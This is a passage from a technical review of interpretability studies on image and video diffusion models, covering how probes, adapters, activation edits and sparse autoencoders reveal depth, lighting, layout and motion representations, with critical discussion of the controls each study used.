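Adapters change the network being studied. Du and colleagues keep them small and train them on little labelled data to avoid adding new knowledge, but even their smallest adapter has about 400,000 weights, roughly 300 times as many as Chen and colleagues' linear depth probe. The adapters also sit inside the network, so later layers can process their corrections nonlinearly.

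The researchers trained the adapters in the same way on a U-Net with random weights, and the resulting normals were poor. The adapters therefore can't solve the task without help from the pretrained network. But this control can't distinguish a network that has computed the normals from one that only has features useful for estimating them. In either case, an adapter would succeed on the pretrained network and fail on a random one.

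Du and colleagues compared linear probes, LoRA adapters and fully fine-tuned models trained on different numbers of photographs. The table gives their mean error in surface normals.

| Training images | Linear probe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 29.10° | 27.73° | 34.40° |
| 1,000 | 28.45° | 22.22° | 25.19° |
| 4,000 | 28.52° | 20.31° | 28.03° |
| 16,000 | 28.22° | 21.26° | 27.39° |

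Du and colleagues infer from the linear probes' poor results that the information is distributed across the network, since each probe reads only one layer. El Banani and colleagues made a similar argument for combining layers. The probes barely improve with more data, which suggests that the main limit is their design rather than a shortage of examples.

With 250 images, though, LoRA's lead over the linear probe is only 1.4°. Most of its eventual lead appears as the number of images rises to 4,000. If the adapter only had to expose a finished map, one might expect a few hundred examples to be enough. The improvement suggests that it learns part of the task from the labels, although a larger set of weights would also need more data just to gather information from many layers. (The comparison with full fine-tuning is less reliable. Its error rises from 25.19° to 28.03° when the data quadruples,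 so its training settings were probably poor.)

As in the probing studies, DINOv2 did about as well as Stable Diffusion, even though it cannot generate pictures. With LoRA and a linear output layer, its mean error on the same photographs was 19.74°, compared with 20.31° for Stable Diffusion with 4,000 training images. Stable Diffusion had the lower median error, 12.54° compared with 13.72°. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how generators use such information.

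The strongest evidence that image generators already encode scene properties comes from an earlier study of StyleGAN that changed none of the model's weights. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023) searched for a fixed offset d to add to the code w from which StyleGAN makes a picture. If G(w) is a bedroom, G(w + d) is a depth map of the same bedroom, and other offsets produce its normals, albedo or shading. Each offset works for every bedroom the model generates. The search typically used about 2,000 pictures, though around 200 were often enough.

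Bhattad and colleagues searched StyleGAN for albedo and shading separately, yet the product of the two maps matched the picture more closely than the product of the maps from the estimator that guided the search. This is some evidence of a good separation but not proof, because an albedo map identical to the picture, multiplied by a uniform shading map, would match the picture perfectly. When the researchers added another offset that changed the light in the room, StyleGAN's normals stayed more stable than those from networks designed to estimate normals. This suggests that StyleGAN's code keeps shape and lighting at least partly separate.

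They also looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture, but didn't find one. They take this as evidence that StyleGAN can't perform arbitrary image transformations. But the offset changes StyleGAN's layers in the same way at every position, so there is no obvious way for it to move a bed across the room. An arbitrary transformation that leaves everything in place would be a more demanding control.

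No one has found a similar offset for Stable Diffusion. Du and colleagues tried textual inversion, which keeps the model frozen and searches for an artificial word that produces the desired output, but the resulting normals were poor. They also instructed InstructPix2Pix, an image editor built on Stable Diffusion, to turn a picture into a normal map, but it returned the picture nearly unchanged. If Stable Diffusion does contain a finished normal map, it's harder to extract than StyleGAN's.

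The adapters therefore support only the narrower conclusion that training on pictures gives Stable Diffusion features from which a small amount of further training can produce normals, depth and probably albedo. It is uncertain whether this holds for shading, because the scores don't separate good shading maps from bad ones and the random-network control tested only normals.

### Copying light between two pictures

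In *PractiLight*, Erel, Dabral and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 carry information about lighting. They used 100 pairs of pictures, each pair showing the same scene under different lighting. For each pair, they inverted both pictures to recover their starting noise, then regenerated the first picture while replacing the activations of one type of layer with those from the second. They then checked how closely the result resembled the second picture.

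Copying the outputs of self-attention layers worked better than copying those of other layer types on all three similarity measures, and the decoder's self-attention layers worked best. This intervention shows that changing self-attention activations can change the lighting of the final image, which a probe cannot show.

The test doesn't show that the self-attention layers specialise in lighting. The two pictures in each pair differ only in their light, so any layer that carries a lot of information about the second picture will appear to transfer its lighting. Self-attention might do equally well with pictures that differ only in their wallpaper. Repeating the test with such pairs would show whether self-attention has a special role in lighting or carries over a picture's appearance in general. The similarity measures also compare general content and appearance, not shadows or the direction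 of the light.

Erel and colleagues suggest that self-attention suits lighting because light connects distant parts of a scene. For example, a lamp may brighten a patch of floor across the room. They measured the attention from a pixel in a reflecting area to the region responsible for the reflected light.

Early in sampling, at noise level 900 of 1,000, much of the pixel's attention was on the light source or reflected object. By level 100, more of it was on areas that looked similar to the pixel's own. The change happened over roughly the first half of sampling. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, the weights at level 900 are about 0.12 on the image and 0.99 on the noise, so the network connects the pixel to the light source or reflected object when only the broadest features of the scene stand out from the noise.

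The published evidence for this pattern is two example scenes, although Erel and colleagues report similar behaviour in other scenes and layers. Attention weights show where information comes from but not what it is about. A lamp is often the brightest thing in a room, and many positions might attend to it early on whether or not its light reaches them. Comparing attention from a pixel that reflects the lamp with attention from a nearby pixel in shadow could test this.

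For FLUX.1, the evidence is a single generated picture of a lamp shining on a toy ball. The positions most strongly linked to the word "light" cluster around the lamp. Erel and colleagues then follow the attention outwards, first to positions that attend to the lamp and then to positions that attend to those, and compare the spread to light bouncing around a room. They average the attention over all four sampling steps, so the example can't show whether FLUX.1 has the same change between early and late steps. Attention might also spread similarly from any prominent object, which could be checked simply by starting from the ball instead of the lamp.

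Erel and colleagues also trained a rank-8 adapter on the self-attention layers to predict direct light, which reaches a surface without first bouncing off another. Unlike Du and colleagues' adapters, it works at every noise level. They trained it on 4,000 computer-rendered pictures of spheres, cubes and boxes in a plain room with one lamp, then used it to relight generated portraits, landscapes, anime and sketches.

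The adapter was trained only on simple shapes in a room, so it couldn't have learned how light falls on a face from its own examples. Its success on portraits must depend largely on what Stable Diffusion had already learned, which makes this better evidence of the model's knowledge than a test on pictures like the adapter's training examples would be. However, Erel and colleagues judged the relit pictures and didn't measure the accuracy of the predicted light maps.

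The relighting method adjusts the latent during sampling to bring the adapter's prediction closer to a light map the user supplies. It makes these adjustments between 5% and 50% of the way through sampling, because starting earlier damages the scene's structure and continuing later blends the light map into the picture. In a study with 44 participants, its results were preferred in 67% of comparisons with IC-Light, which was trained on about 10 million images.

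The ranking was different on an automatic score, the average difference between the finished picture and the requested light map. IC-Light scored 0.10, Erel and colleagues' method 0.13 and the untouched pictures 0.23, with lower scores meaning a closer match. But a crude half-and-half blend of picture and light map scored 0.057, so the score is a poor guide to how convincing the light looks. Erel and colleagues' method also gets help with shadows from ControlNet, an add-on network that here makes the picture follow outlines, including the hard shadow edges in the requested light map.

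Coloured light remains a problem. Erel and colleagues report that handling it seemed to require much more training data, probably because the adapter would have to separate the colour of the light from the colour of the surface. If they are right, that separation isn't already available to the adapter in the self-attention layers.

Individual attention heads may differ in their effect on lighting. Each self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has eight heads, which compute attention separately. Erel and colleagues copied one head per layer and found that lighting transferred better with the head their adapter had changed most than with the one it had changed least. In *Where and How to Perturb* (2025), disturbing single heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 to guide sampling sometimes added a glow or changed the style of lighting, while disturbing other heads altered shape or colour.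 Both results come from selected examples, so they identify heads worth testing but don't establish that any head affects only lighting.

### Spheres painted into photographs

Film-makers often measure the light on a set by photographing a mirror ball, which reflects nearly everything around it, including what is behind the camera. *DiffusionLight* (2023) uses Stable Diffusion XL to paint a chrome ball into an ordinary photograph, with a depth-guided ControlNet to fix the ball's position. Software then unwraps the reflection into an environment map. An adapter produces darker and brighter versions of the ball, which together show how intense the light sources are.

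*DiffusionLight-Turbo* (Chinchuthakun, Phongthawee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the original method was competitive with StyleLight, a system trained on panoramas for this purpose, and did better on two of three measures in both test collections. Stable Diffusion XL had instead learned from billions of captioned pictures. The adapter was trained on synthetic chrome balls, so it may have taught the model about lighting rather than revealed what the model had already learned. But a ball in a new photograph can match its surroundings only if the model uses evidence from that photograph.

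Single attempts were unreliable, so the method had to paint many balls and take their median before producing the final one. Some starting noise produced disco balls regardless of the photograph. Part of the variation between attempts is legitimate, since a photograph rarely determines what is behind the camera, but the disco balls are errors. The good benchmark scores therefore reflect the consensus of many attempts more than the lighting in any one generated picture.

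The faster method replaces the repeated painting with a second adapter that predicts the median ball directly. This adapter runs only for the first fifth of sampling, and then the original adapter takes over and adds detail. Chinchuthakun and colleagues chose this division because they observed that the early steps largely determine the lighting. Yamamoto and colleagues also inferred that lighting settles early. Noise hides broad areas of light and dark last, so sampling settles them first, which is enough to explain both results. A sharp shadow edge would be a better test of whether the timing is specific to lighting.

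Grey spheres allow a more precise measurement of light direction. Giroux and colleagues covered the real spheres in the Multi-Illumination photographs with plain grey discs and used 16 generators to paint matte spheres there. They estimated the light direction from the shading of each painted sphere. The median error was 11.4° for FLUX.1 Fill, the best model, and 34.8° for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the worst. Their estimates could be wrong by up to about 9° on real spheres, so the best result is close to the limit of what they could measure.

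We can infer something about the activations from this test, even though it doesn't read them. The grey disc contains no information about the light, so the shading on the painted sphere must come from the rest of the photograph. In a latent diffusion model, nearly all of that information has to pass through the denoiser's activations. FLUX.1 Fill's activations must therefore contain fairly accurate information about light direction, though a linear probe might not be able to read it. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from shadows. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, drew missing shadows in the right direction in 85.9% of scenes.

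A generator could also shade a sphere by copying the pattern of light on a nearby object. To test this, Giroux and colleagues had each model paint two spheres in different parts of the room and compared the angle between the light directions on the spheres with the true angle. For 12 of the 16 models, the median difference was within 5° of zero. They conclude that most models represent how light varies across a scene. The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this median, so a model with large errors in both directions could still score close to zero.

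Stable Diffusion 2.0 systematically made the light on the two spheres too similar, by about 7°. Giroux and colleagues suggest that its U-Net forms one lighting estimate for the whole scene, partly because it has no signal for absolute position. But Loos and Linhardt could read position from Stable Diffusion's activations, which makes the lack of a position signal doubtful. The U-Net might still fail to combine position with lighting, and a probe for light direction at each sphere could test this.

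## Changing activations to change the scene

If the denoiser uses the depth map that a probe reads, changing the map during sampling should change the scene to match. With a deterministic sampler, any difference in the final image must come from the edit.

When Erel and colleagues swapped activations to change the lighting, they copied everything a layer held about a second picture. A probe-guided edit is more selective because it changes the activations only until the probe's output matches a target for where things should be in the finished picture.

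### Moving an object

Chen and colleagues made edits of this kind in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the probes they had already fitted. For each test picture, they shifted the main object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, choosing the directions at random. They then restarted sampling with the same caption and noise. Before each chosen layer passed on its activations, they adjusted them until the probe gave the shifted mask. Sampling then continued with the edited activations, which affected all later layers and steps.

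The adjustment uses the gradient

g = ∂L(p(a), d′) / ∂a

where a is the layer's activations, p is the probe with its weights frozen, d′ is the shifted mask, and L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and d′. Moving a against g reduces the mismatch. Chen and colleagues did this in small steps with Adam, a standard optimiser. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map and filled the gaps with the values at its edges.

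Five random shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave about 1,855 trials per property. TRACER and MiDaS, the networks that had supplied the probes' labels, measured the mask and depth of the finished pictures.

| Edited property | Self-attention layers edited | Steps edited, of 15 | Match between target and original picture | Match between target and edited picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
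| Object mask | 9, all in the decoder | 1 to 5 | Median Dice 0.46 | Median Dice 0.69 |
| Depth map | All 16 | 1 to 3 | Median RMSE 1.02 | Median RMSE 0.63 |

A rough calculation turns the Dice scores into distances. If the object were a square, an overlap of 0.46 after a shift of 105 pixels in each direction would make it about 325 pixels wide. An overlap of 0.69 would then leave it about 55 pixels short of its target in each direction, so it would have moved roughly half the distance. (It may have moved further, because Dice also falls if the object changes shape.)

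The depth edits may have come closer to their limit. In unedited runs, the probe's depth map differed from MiDaS's by about 0.53 on average at step 5, so even a picture that followed the edited depth map perfectly would probably show an error of about that size. The median error for the edited pictures was 0.63.

Edits made later in sampling couldn't effectively move the object. Extending the mask edits beyond five steps, or the depth edits beyond three, changed almost nothing. Layout therefore becomes readable while it can still be changed. That late edits fail is less informative, since by then the latent shows the object in its old place and moving it would be hard with any method.

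### Layout or distance?

Shifting a depth map changes where things are in the picture, but not how far away they are. A network that encoded only the outlines of objects, not their distance, might do well on this test. The 1,855 depth trials are therefore better evidence that the model uses layout than that it uses depth.

Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test that did change distance. They copied an object's depth values to another place in the depth map, then made the copy progressively more distant. A second object appeared in the finished picture and seemed to recede. In some examples it blurred, and in one it also shrank.

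The change in size is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues had already shrunk the distant object in the target map to keep the perspective correct. The model could have drawn the object smaller just to match the smaller outline. The blur is more interesting because a depth map contains no blur, so the model may have associated greater distance with being out of focus.

The effect was not measured, because each target map had to be made by hand. An experiment to measure it would keep all outlines fixed, change only one object's encoded distance, and compare the target distance with a depth estimate from the finished picture.

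### Would any edit of the same size work?

The baselines of 0.46 and 1.02 compare the target with the unedited picture. They show that the edits moved the scene towards the target, but not that the probe's direction in activation space was responsible, because an equally large edit in another direction might have done the same.

Random damage is an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't move an object towards whichever of five targets the researchers chose. A more plausible explanation is that any mask-shaped disturbance attracts an object. A linear probe's gradient is the same vector at every position, scaled by a different amount. The edit therefore adds a mask-shaped patch to the activations, and later layers might treat any such patch as an object's outline.

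To test this, one could keep the patch and its strength but replace the vector with a random one, or with one from a probe for an unrelated property such as colour. If the object moved just as far, the effect would not be specific to depth or saliency. Replacing Adam with plain gradient steps would also help. Adam scales the change to each activation separately, and its first step changes every activation by about the same amount, however little weight the probe gives it. If the probe's weights are normally distributed, over a third of the squared change in that step lies outside the probe's direction.

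*From Edges to Depth* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a vision transformer, a network that analyses images instead of generating them. It removes the depth direction from every activation vector h,

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and repeats the removal with 10 random directions. Random directions set a low bar, though. Each vector has 768 numbers, so a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of the variance, and removing it should do little harm. A fairer control would be a direction with as much variance as the depth direction.

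### Making a ball roll the other way

The best-controlled edit in recent generators concerns motion. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video diffusion transformers. They used noised clips from a physics simulator, including clips of a ball rolling across a floor, to fit probes. They then used a probe for the ball's direction to edit activations during generation.

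The researchers chose 52 starting noises from which each model normally generated a ball rolling left. During the first 10 of 40 steps, they rotated each token's activations in one block about a quarter of the way towards the probe's vector for rightward motion. As a control, they applied the same rotation towards the opposite vector. They also tried changing only the caption, so that the ball was described as leaving by the right edge. An automatic tracker classified the ball's motion.

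| Model | Edit towards right: rolls right | Caption asks for right: rolls right | Edit towards left: rolls right | Edit towards left: still rolls left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion weights) | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 1.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

(The 1.7% would be less than one clip in 52, so at least that figure must come from a different count.)

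The reversed edit never made the ball roll right, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the reversals. Chen and colleagues' experiment lacked this kind of comparison. But the last column shows that the edits also damaged the clips. When the edit pushed Open-Sora towards the motion it was already going to produce, the tracker classified the ball as rolling left in only a third of the clips. In the rest, the motion was vertical, ambiguous or too broken to track.

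It is also unclear whether the probe's vectors represent direction alone. Kneifl and colleagues used a separate vector for every token, 32,760 for Wan, but simulated only 200 rolling clips. Their probes use ridge regression, which makes the fitted weights a weighted sum of the training examples. Rotating activations towards those weights is therefore a little like mixing in activations from clips of balls that roll right. The balls started near the centre, so those that rolled right were on the right-hand side of the later frames. The edit might work by adding information about where the ball should appear, without changing any representation of its direction.

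When the researchers used one averaged vector at every token, the steering failed. Weak edits had no clear effect, and stronger ones ruined the video before the ball changed course. They suggest this happened because the ball occupies only a few tokens, so averaging loses nearly all the signal. Chen and colleagues also used one vector per layer but varied its strength from place to place, which may be why their edits worked.

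The same difficulty limits what we can conclude from a failed edit. In Wan, probes on the tokens around the object explained 92% of the variance in the strength of gravity, but Kneifl and colleagues couldn't steer gravity. Wan may still use this information, since averaged vectors also failed to steer the ball's direction, which probes could read almost perfectly.

### Activations the model never produces

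Even an edit that changes activations only along the probe's direction may produce activations that never occur in ordinary sampling. Suppose that two numbers in a layer are always equal in normal runs, and that a later unit responds only to the difference between them. The unit is normally inactive, but an edit that raises only one of the numbers activates it. If the unit affects layout, the object moves through a mechanism that the model never uses without the edit.

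Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common editing methods push activations outside their normal distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others, which they call "pernicious", activate hidden pathways like the one above. Swapping in activations from another ordinary run, as Huang and Chang did, can still produce activations outside the normal distribution. For example, if normal activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc.

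Optimised edits may be especially prone to this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen then trained an intervention to make the models switch between "he" and "she". When the pathways produced unusual values in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the pathways.

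Checking whether the edited activations looked normal didn't expose these cases. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than other successful edits. Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers, in which they repeated each edit while holding every later unit within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual.

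Planted pathways show only that the problem is possible. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits did, but only for an intervention designed to avoid the main directions of variation.

Chen and colleagues could run a similar test on Stable Diffusion. They would record the ranges of the later layers' activations in ordinary runs where the object is in the target position, then repeat the edit with those layers held within these ranges. If the object still moved, a hidden pathway would be a less likely explanation. The realism of the edited pictures doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because at least ten unedited steps follow the edits and may turn even an unusual latent into a convincing picture.

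A linear edit can also push activations outside their normal range when the property is encoded along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop. Moving its activations along the loop from one day to another made its answers pass through the days in order, while moving them in a straight line made the answers jump between non-neighbouring days. If Stable Diffusion encodes depth along a curve, a linear probe might still read it fairly well, but a large edit along the probe's direction would leave the curve. An edit that followed the curve would then be a better test.

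### Why objects may stop halfway

If later layers averaged an edited copy of the layout with an unedited one, the object would move half the distance, much as it did in the mask experiment. An unedited copy could remain in the encoder's self-attention layers, which Chen and colleagues left alone in that experiment, or in the convolutions, which they never edited. The starting noise also favours the original layout. Depth edits worked better when they changed all the self-attention layers, as one would expect if several layers contain overlapping information.

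The denoiser also recomputes its activations at each step. Only the latent passes from one step to the next, so an edit to the activations affects later steps only through the latent. If the edit changes the latent only slightly, the denoiser may recover the old layout at the next step.

Probes on the unedited layers and steps could show where this happens. If the probes still gave the original depth map after an edit, those layers might hold a second representation, and the researchers could edit them as well. *From Edges to Depth* runs a precise version of this test on 20 pairs of images with very different depths. It swaps only the depth-direction component at one layer and measures how much the depth readings in later layers change. If the effect persists at nearly full strength, the later layers are mostly passing the value on, but if it fades, they partly recompute depth from the rest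 of the activations.

### Steering a video model through depth and normals

Hong and colleagues steered Wan 2.1 in a similar way, but through the nonlinear decoder they had built to preview its videos. About 10% of the way through sampling, they kept the decoder frozen and used gradients to adjust Wan's activations to bring the decoded map closer to a target.

To make the target for base colour, Hong and colleagues grouped the decoded colours and shifted them towards another group. For depth, they sharpened the edges in the depth map, and for surface normals they flipped the vertical component. The published examples include variations of a car on a sunny road with different colours. Lighting and texture stayed much the same, which Hong and colleagues think is because later steps handle them.

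Some edits failed. The researchers added a sphere at the 20th layer, but it gradually dissolved and lost its shape in the following steps. Removing half of the depth map also failed, as did turning surfaces to face physically implausible directions. Wan may be unable to generate impossible geometry, but the researchers also suggest other causes, including the decoder's limited capacity and activations outside its training range.

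These examples are weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues' experiment. Hong and colleagues report no success rate or control edits, since their aim was to give users a way to vary a video. Their edits are also more likely to exploit quirks of the decoder, because it is nonlinear. A linear probe's gradient is always a combination of the same few weight vectors, but a nonlinear decoder's gradient changes with the activations. Following that gradient can make the decoder's output match the target while the scene represented in Wan's activations hardly changes. The dissolving sphere could be an example of this.

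### Camera view and layout in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' depth edits on a recent image generator such as FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5. Related work on diffusion transformers changes the camera's movement or the arrangement of objects.

*Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) shifts the predicted clean latent and the velocity during sampling, as if the camera had moved. The correct shift depends on depth, because nearby things move further across the picture than distant ones when a camera moves sideways. Yet setting every depth to 1 worked about as well as using estimated depth maps. A video can therefore appear to follow a camera command even when the edit contains no information about the scene's shape. Either the model adds the missing differences in movement itself or the evaluation isn't sensitive to them.

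*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) edits sparse features to place an object in a chosen quarter of the picture. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) goes further in tracing how a model positions objects. It trains small diffusion transformers from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle".

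In a model whose text encoder gave each word a fixed random code, one cross-attention head linked the words for a spatial relation to positions in the picture. For "above", its attention was strongest at the top and faded towards the bottom. This pattern appeared at the first sampling step, before the latent contained any image. When the researchers blocked this head's access to the relation words, the share of pictures with the correct arrangement fell from 67% to 33%. Blocking other heads' access had a negligible effect. Chen and colleagues' experiment did not include a comparison of this kind.

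A second head then used the first head's marks to fill in the right shape at each place. Blocking the second head's access to the shape words reduced the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%.

When Wang and colleagues used T5, a pretrained text encoder that mixes information between words, the model instead got the arrangement mainly from the word for the second shape. Subtracting the "lower left" component from that word's code and adding three times the "lower right" component moved the shapes to match the new relation without changing their colours or forms.

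These experiments show in unusual detail how a caption can determine a layout, but only a two-dimensional layout that the caption specifies. Stable Diffusion's depth maps include much that no caption mentions, such as the distance to the far wall of a hotel room. The method is also harder to apply to larger models. In PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained image generator, Wang and colleagues found a few heads strongly associated with placement, but the model had appreciable accuracy on only 8 of the 30 object pairs they tried.

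## Features found without labels

A linear probe finds only the property it is trained to find, so a probe for depth can't reveal that a network also encodes the edges of shadows. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into recurring components, called features, without using labels, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. If a latent diffusion model relies on depth or lighting, some of its features might track them. Most of the features that researchers have identified so far represent objects, styles and two-dimensional layout, partly because the methods used to name features could identify little else.

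### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder is a small separate network trained on saved activations. It takes the activation vector a at one position, converts it into a list of feature strengths s, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (a − b)))

â = W_dec · s + b

Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the offset b to reduce the squared error ‖a − â‖². ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a fixed direction in activation space, so the rebuilt vector â is b plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. In a typical case, a has 1,280 numbers and the autoencoder has 5,120 features, of which at most 10 can be active at a position. Some features may stop activating altogether, so training usually includes an extra term that makes idle features reconstruct what the active ones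 missed.

Researchers look for more features than an activation vector has numbers because they suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions for different concepts have to overlap, which does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once.

That assumption fits objects better than it fits depth or lighting. Most positions in most images contain no dog, for example, but nearly every position has a depth and some amount of light. Suppose the activations contain a term d · w, where d is how much farther away a position is than average and w is a fixed direction. A linear probe can read d with a single set of weights. An autoencoder can't give a feature a negative strength, so it needs one feature along w for far positions and another along −w for near ones, and one of the two would take up one of the k active features at almost every position.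 Training might instead divide the range among narrower features, such as "distant hills" and "tabletop", which would look like object features. Failing to find a single depth feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't encode depth.

### Composition at the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi applied the method to Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model that Chen and colleagues had probed for depth. They generated pictures from 200,000 captions, using 50 steps per picture, and recorded what three transformer blocks added to their input at the first, middle and last steps. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block at each of these steps. One of the blocks is in the second decoder block of the U-Net, where linear probes had predicted depth most accurately.

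To name the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated another 40,000 pictures and used vision networks to outline and name the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if the area where the feature was active and the area inside the object's outline had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area that two shapes share divided by the total area they cover.

They then used the named features to predict where the objects in 5,000 new captions would appear. At the first step, when the latent is pure noise, predictions from the bottleneck reached an average IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the middle step. The last step added more detail than layout. For example, the predicted area for a church no longer included its doors and windows, probably because these now had their own features.

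An IoU of 0.26 is modest, since two shapes of equal size with that score share about 41% of their area. The study doesn't compare the predictions with a simple guess based on where such objects usually appear. The caption may also account for some of the score, since a caption about men walking in front of palm trees suggests part of the layout. To measure how much of the score comes from the caption alone, one could predict each picture's layout from the features of another picture made with the same caption but different noise.

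Tinaz and colleagues also used these features to edit pictures during sampling. To place an object, they added its feature directions to the bottleneck's activations in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position. The last column gives the style edits' LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look.

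| Stage of editing | Object ends up in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeds | Visible change (LPIPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object would land in the intended quarter of the image 25% of the time by chance, so only the early placement edits clearly worked. In one middle-stage edit, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, but the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left became a book. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed little except fine texture.

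The success rates for style are misleadingly high because an edit counts as a success if it brings the picture any closer to the words attached to the feature, which an arbitrary change might do about half the time. The average improvement is more informative, and it was 0.021 for middle edits, about three times as large as for early or late ones.

The placement edits are hard to compare across stages because Tinaz and colleagues used a strength setting of 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for late ones. They suggest that early edits needed a high setting because information can bypass the bottleneck through the U-Net's direct connections and through the denoiser's pass with an empty caption. Middle edits might therefore have failed partly because they were weaker. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' edits also stopped having much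 effect after the early steps.

### Differences between layers

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studies SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps to generate an image. The researchers trained their autoencoders on one-step generation, so any differences in function they found had to be between layers rather than between steps.

The researchers switched off each of the U-Net's 11 transformer blocks in turn and chose the four with the largest effects. Removing an encoder block called down.2.1 changed the size, orientation and framing of objects. Of the two decoder blocks, removing up.0.0 mostly affected local details, and removing up.0.1 took away much of the colour and texture. The role of the fourth block, in the bottleneck, was hard to describe. The features of these blocks fitted the same pattern. With an empty caption, activating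 a single down.2.1 feature often produced a recognisable object or scene, while activating an up.0.1 feature produced something like a sheet of texture.

Surkov and colleagues also transferred features between runs that had the same starting noise but slightly different captions, such as one about a pig and one about a bunny. The features selected by their method came mostly from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and mostly from up.0.0 for other changes. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because features there had such visible effects. The paired pictures may already have had similar layouts, leaving little composition to transfer.

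In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) added noise to real photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5, and averaged the activations over all positions in each photograph. They then trained autoencoders on these averages. For pictures of pets, features from the bottleneck grouped animals by their position in the frame, features from the second decoder block grouped them by breed, and features from the third responded to textures such as grass.

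Averaging over positions makes it impossible to find a feature that traces a depth map. Grouping by position can still appear after averaging because the activations themselves encode position, as Loos and Linhardt found. The breed result is a reason to be careful about labelling layers by function, because the same block can look like a breed detector or a depth estimator depending on the test.

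The features also depend on the photographs used. When the collection included objects as different as ships and elephants, the bottleneck's features grouped pictures by type of object. The best noise level also changed, from 25 of 1,000 for the pets to 200 for the more varied objects. Kim and colleagues measured a feature's purity by the standard deviation of the class numbers of its top pictures. Since the numbering of breeds is largely arbitrary, small differences in that score mean little.

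They found fewer groupings by position in a diffusion transformer and suggested that it encodes less spatial detail than a U-Net. That conclusion is probably too broad, because Hong and colleagues could read depth from Wan 2.1, which is also a transformer.

### Following a feature through sampling

A denoiser's input ranges from pure noise to an almost finished picture, and its activations change accordingly, whereas a language model applies the same computation to each word. Tinaz and colleagues used a separate autoencoder for each step, which avoids this problem but produces unrelated lists of features. For example, feature 524 responds to beach scenes at the middle step. To find its counterpart at the first step, feature 2,366, the researchers had to look for the feature whose object names had the most similar word vectors.

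Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead trained one autoencoder per layer of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, for all noise levels. They first rescale and shift the activations by amounts that depend on the noise level t:

a′ = a · (1 + scale_t) + shift_t

These amounts start from the values that PixArt-α itself uses to adjust its layers to the noise level. The adjustment lets one set of features cover the whole process, but it doesn't separate what is new at a step from what the network has carried over from earlier steps.

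Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, address that problem. They recorded the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during sampling and fitted a linear map from each point to the next. These maps explained about two thirds of the variance at the later points. The researchers then subtracted the prediction and kept the remainder:

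r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_(i−1) + c_i)

Here a_i is the standardised activation at point i, and W_i and c_i define the linear map. One autoencoder receives the first activation and all five remainders together. Content that first appears at the third point and persists would be present in four of the six original activations, but in only one remainder if the linear maps carry it forward. About 64% of this autoencoder's features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the original activations.

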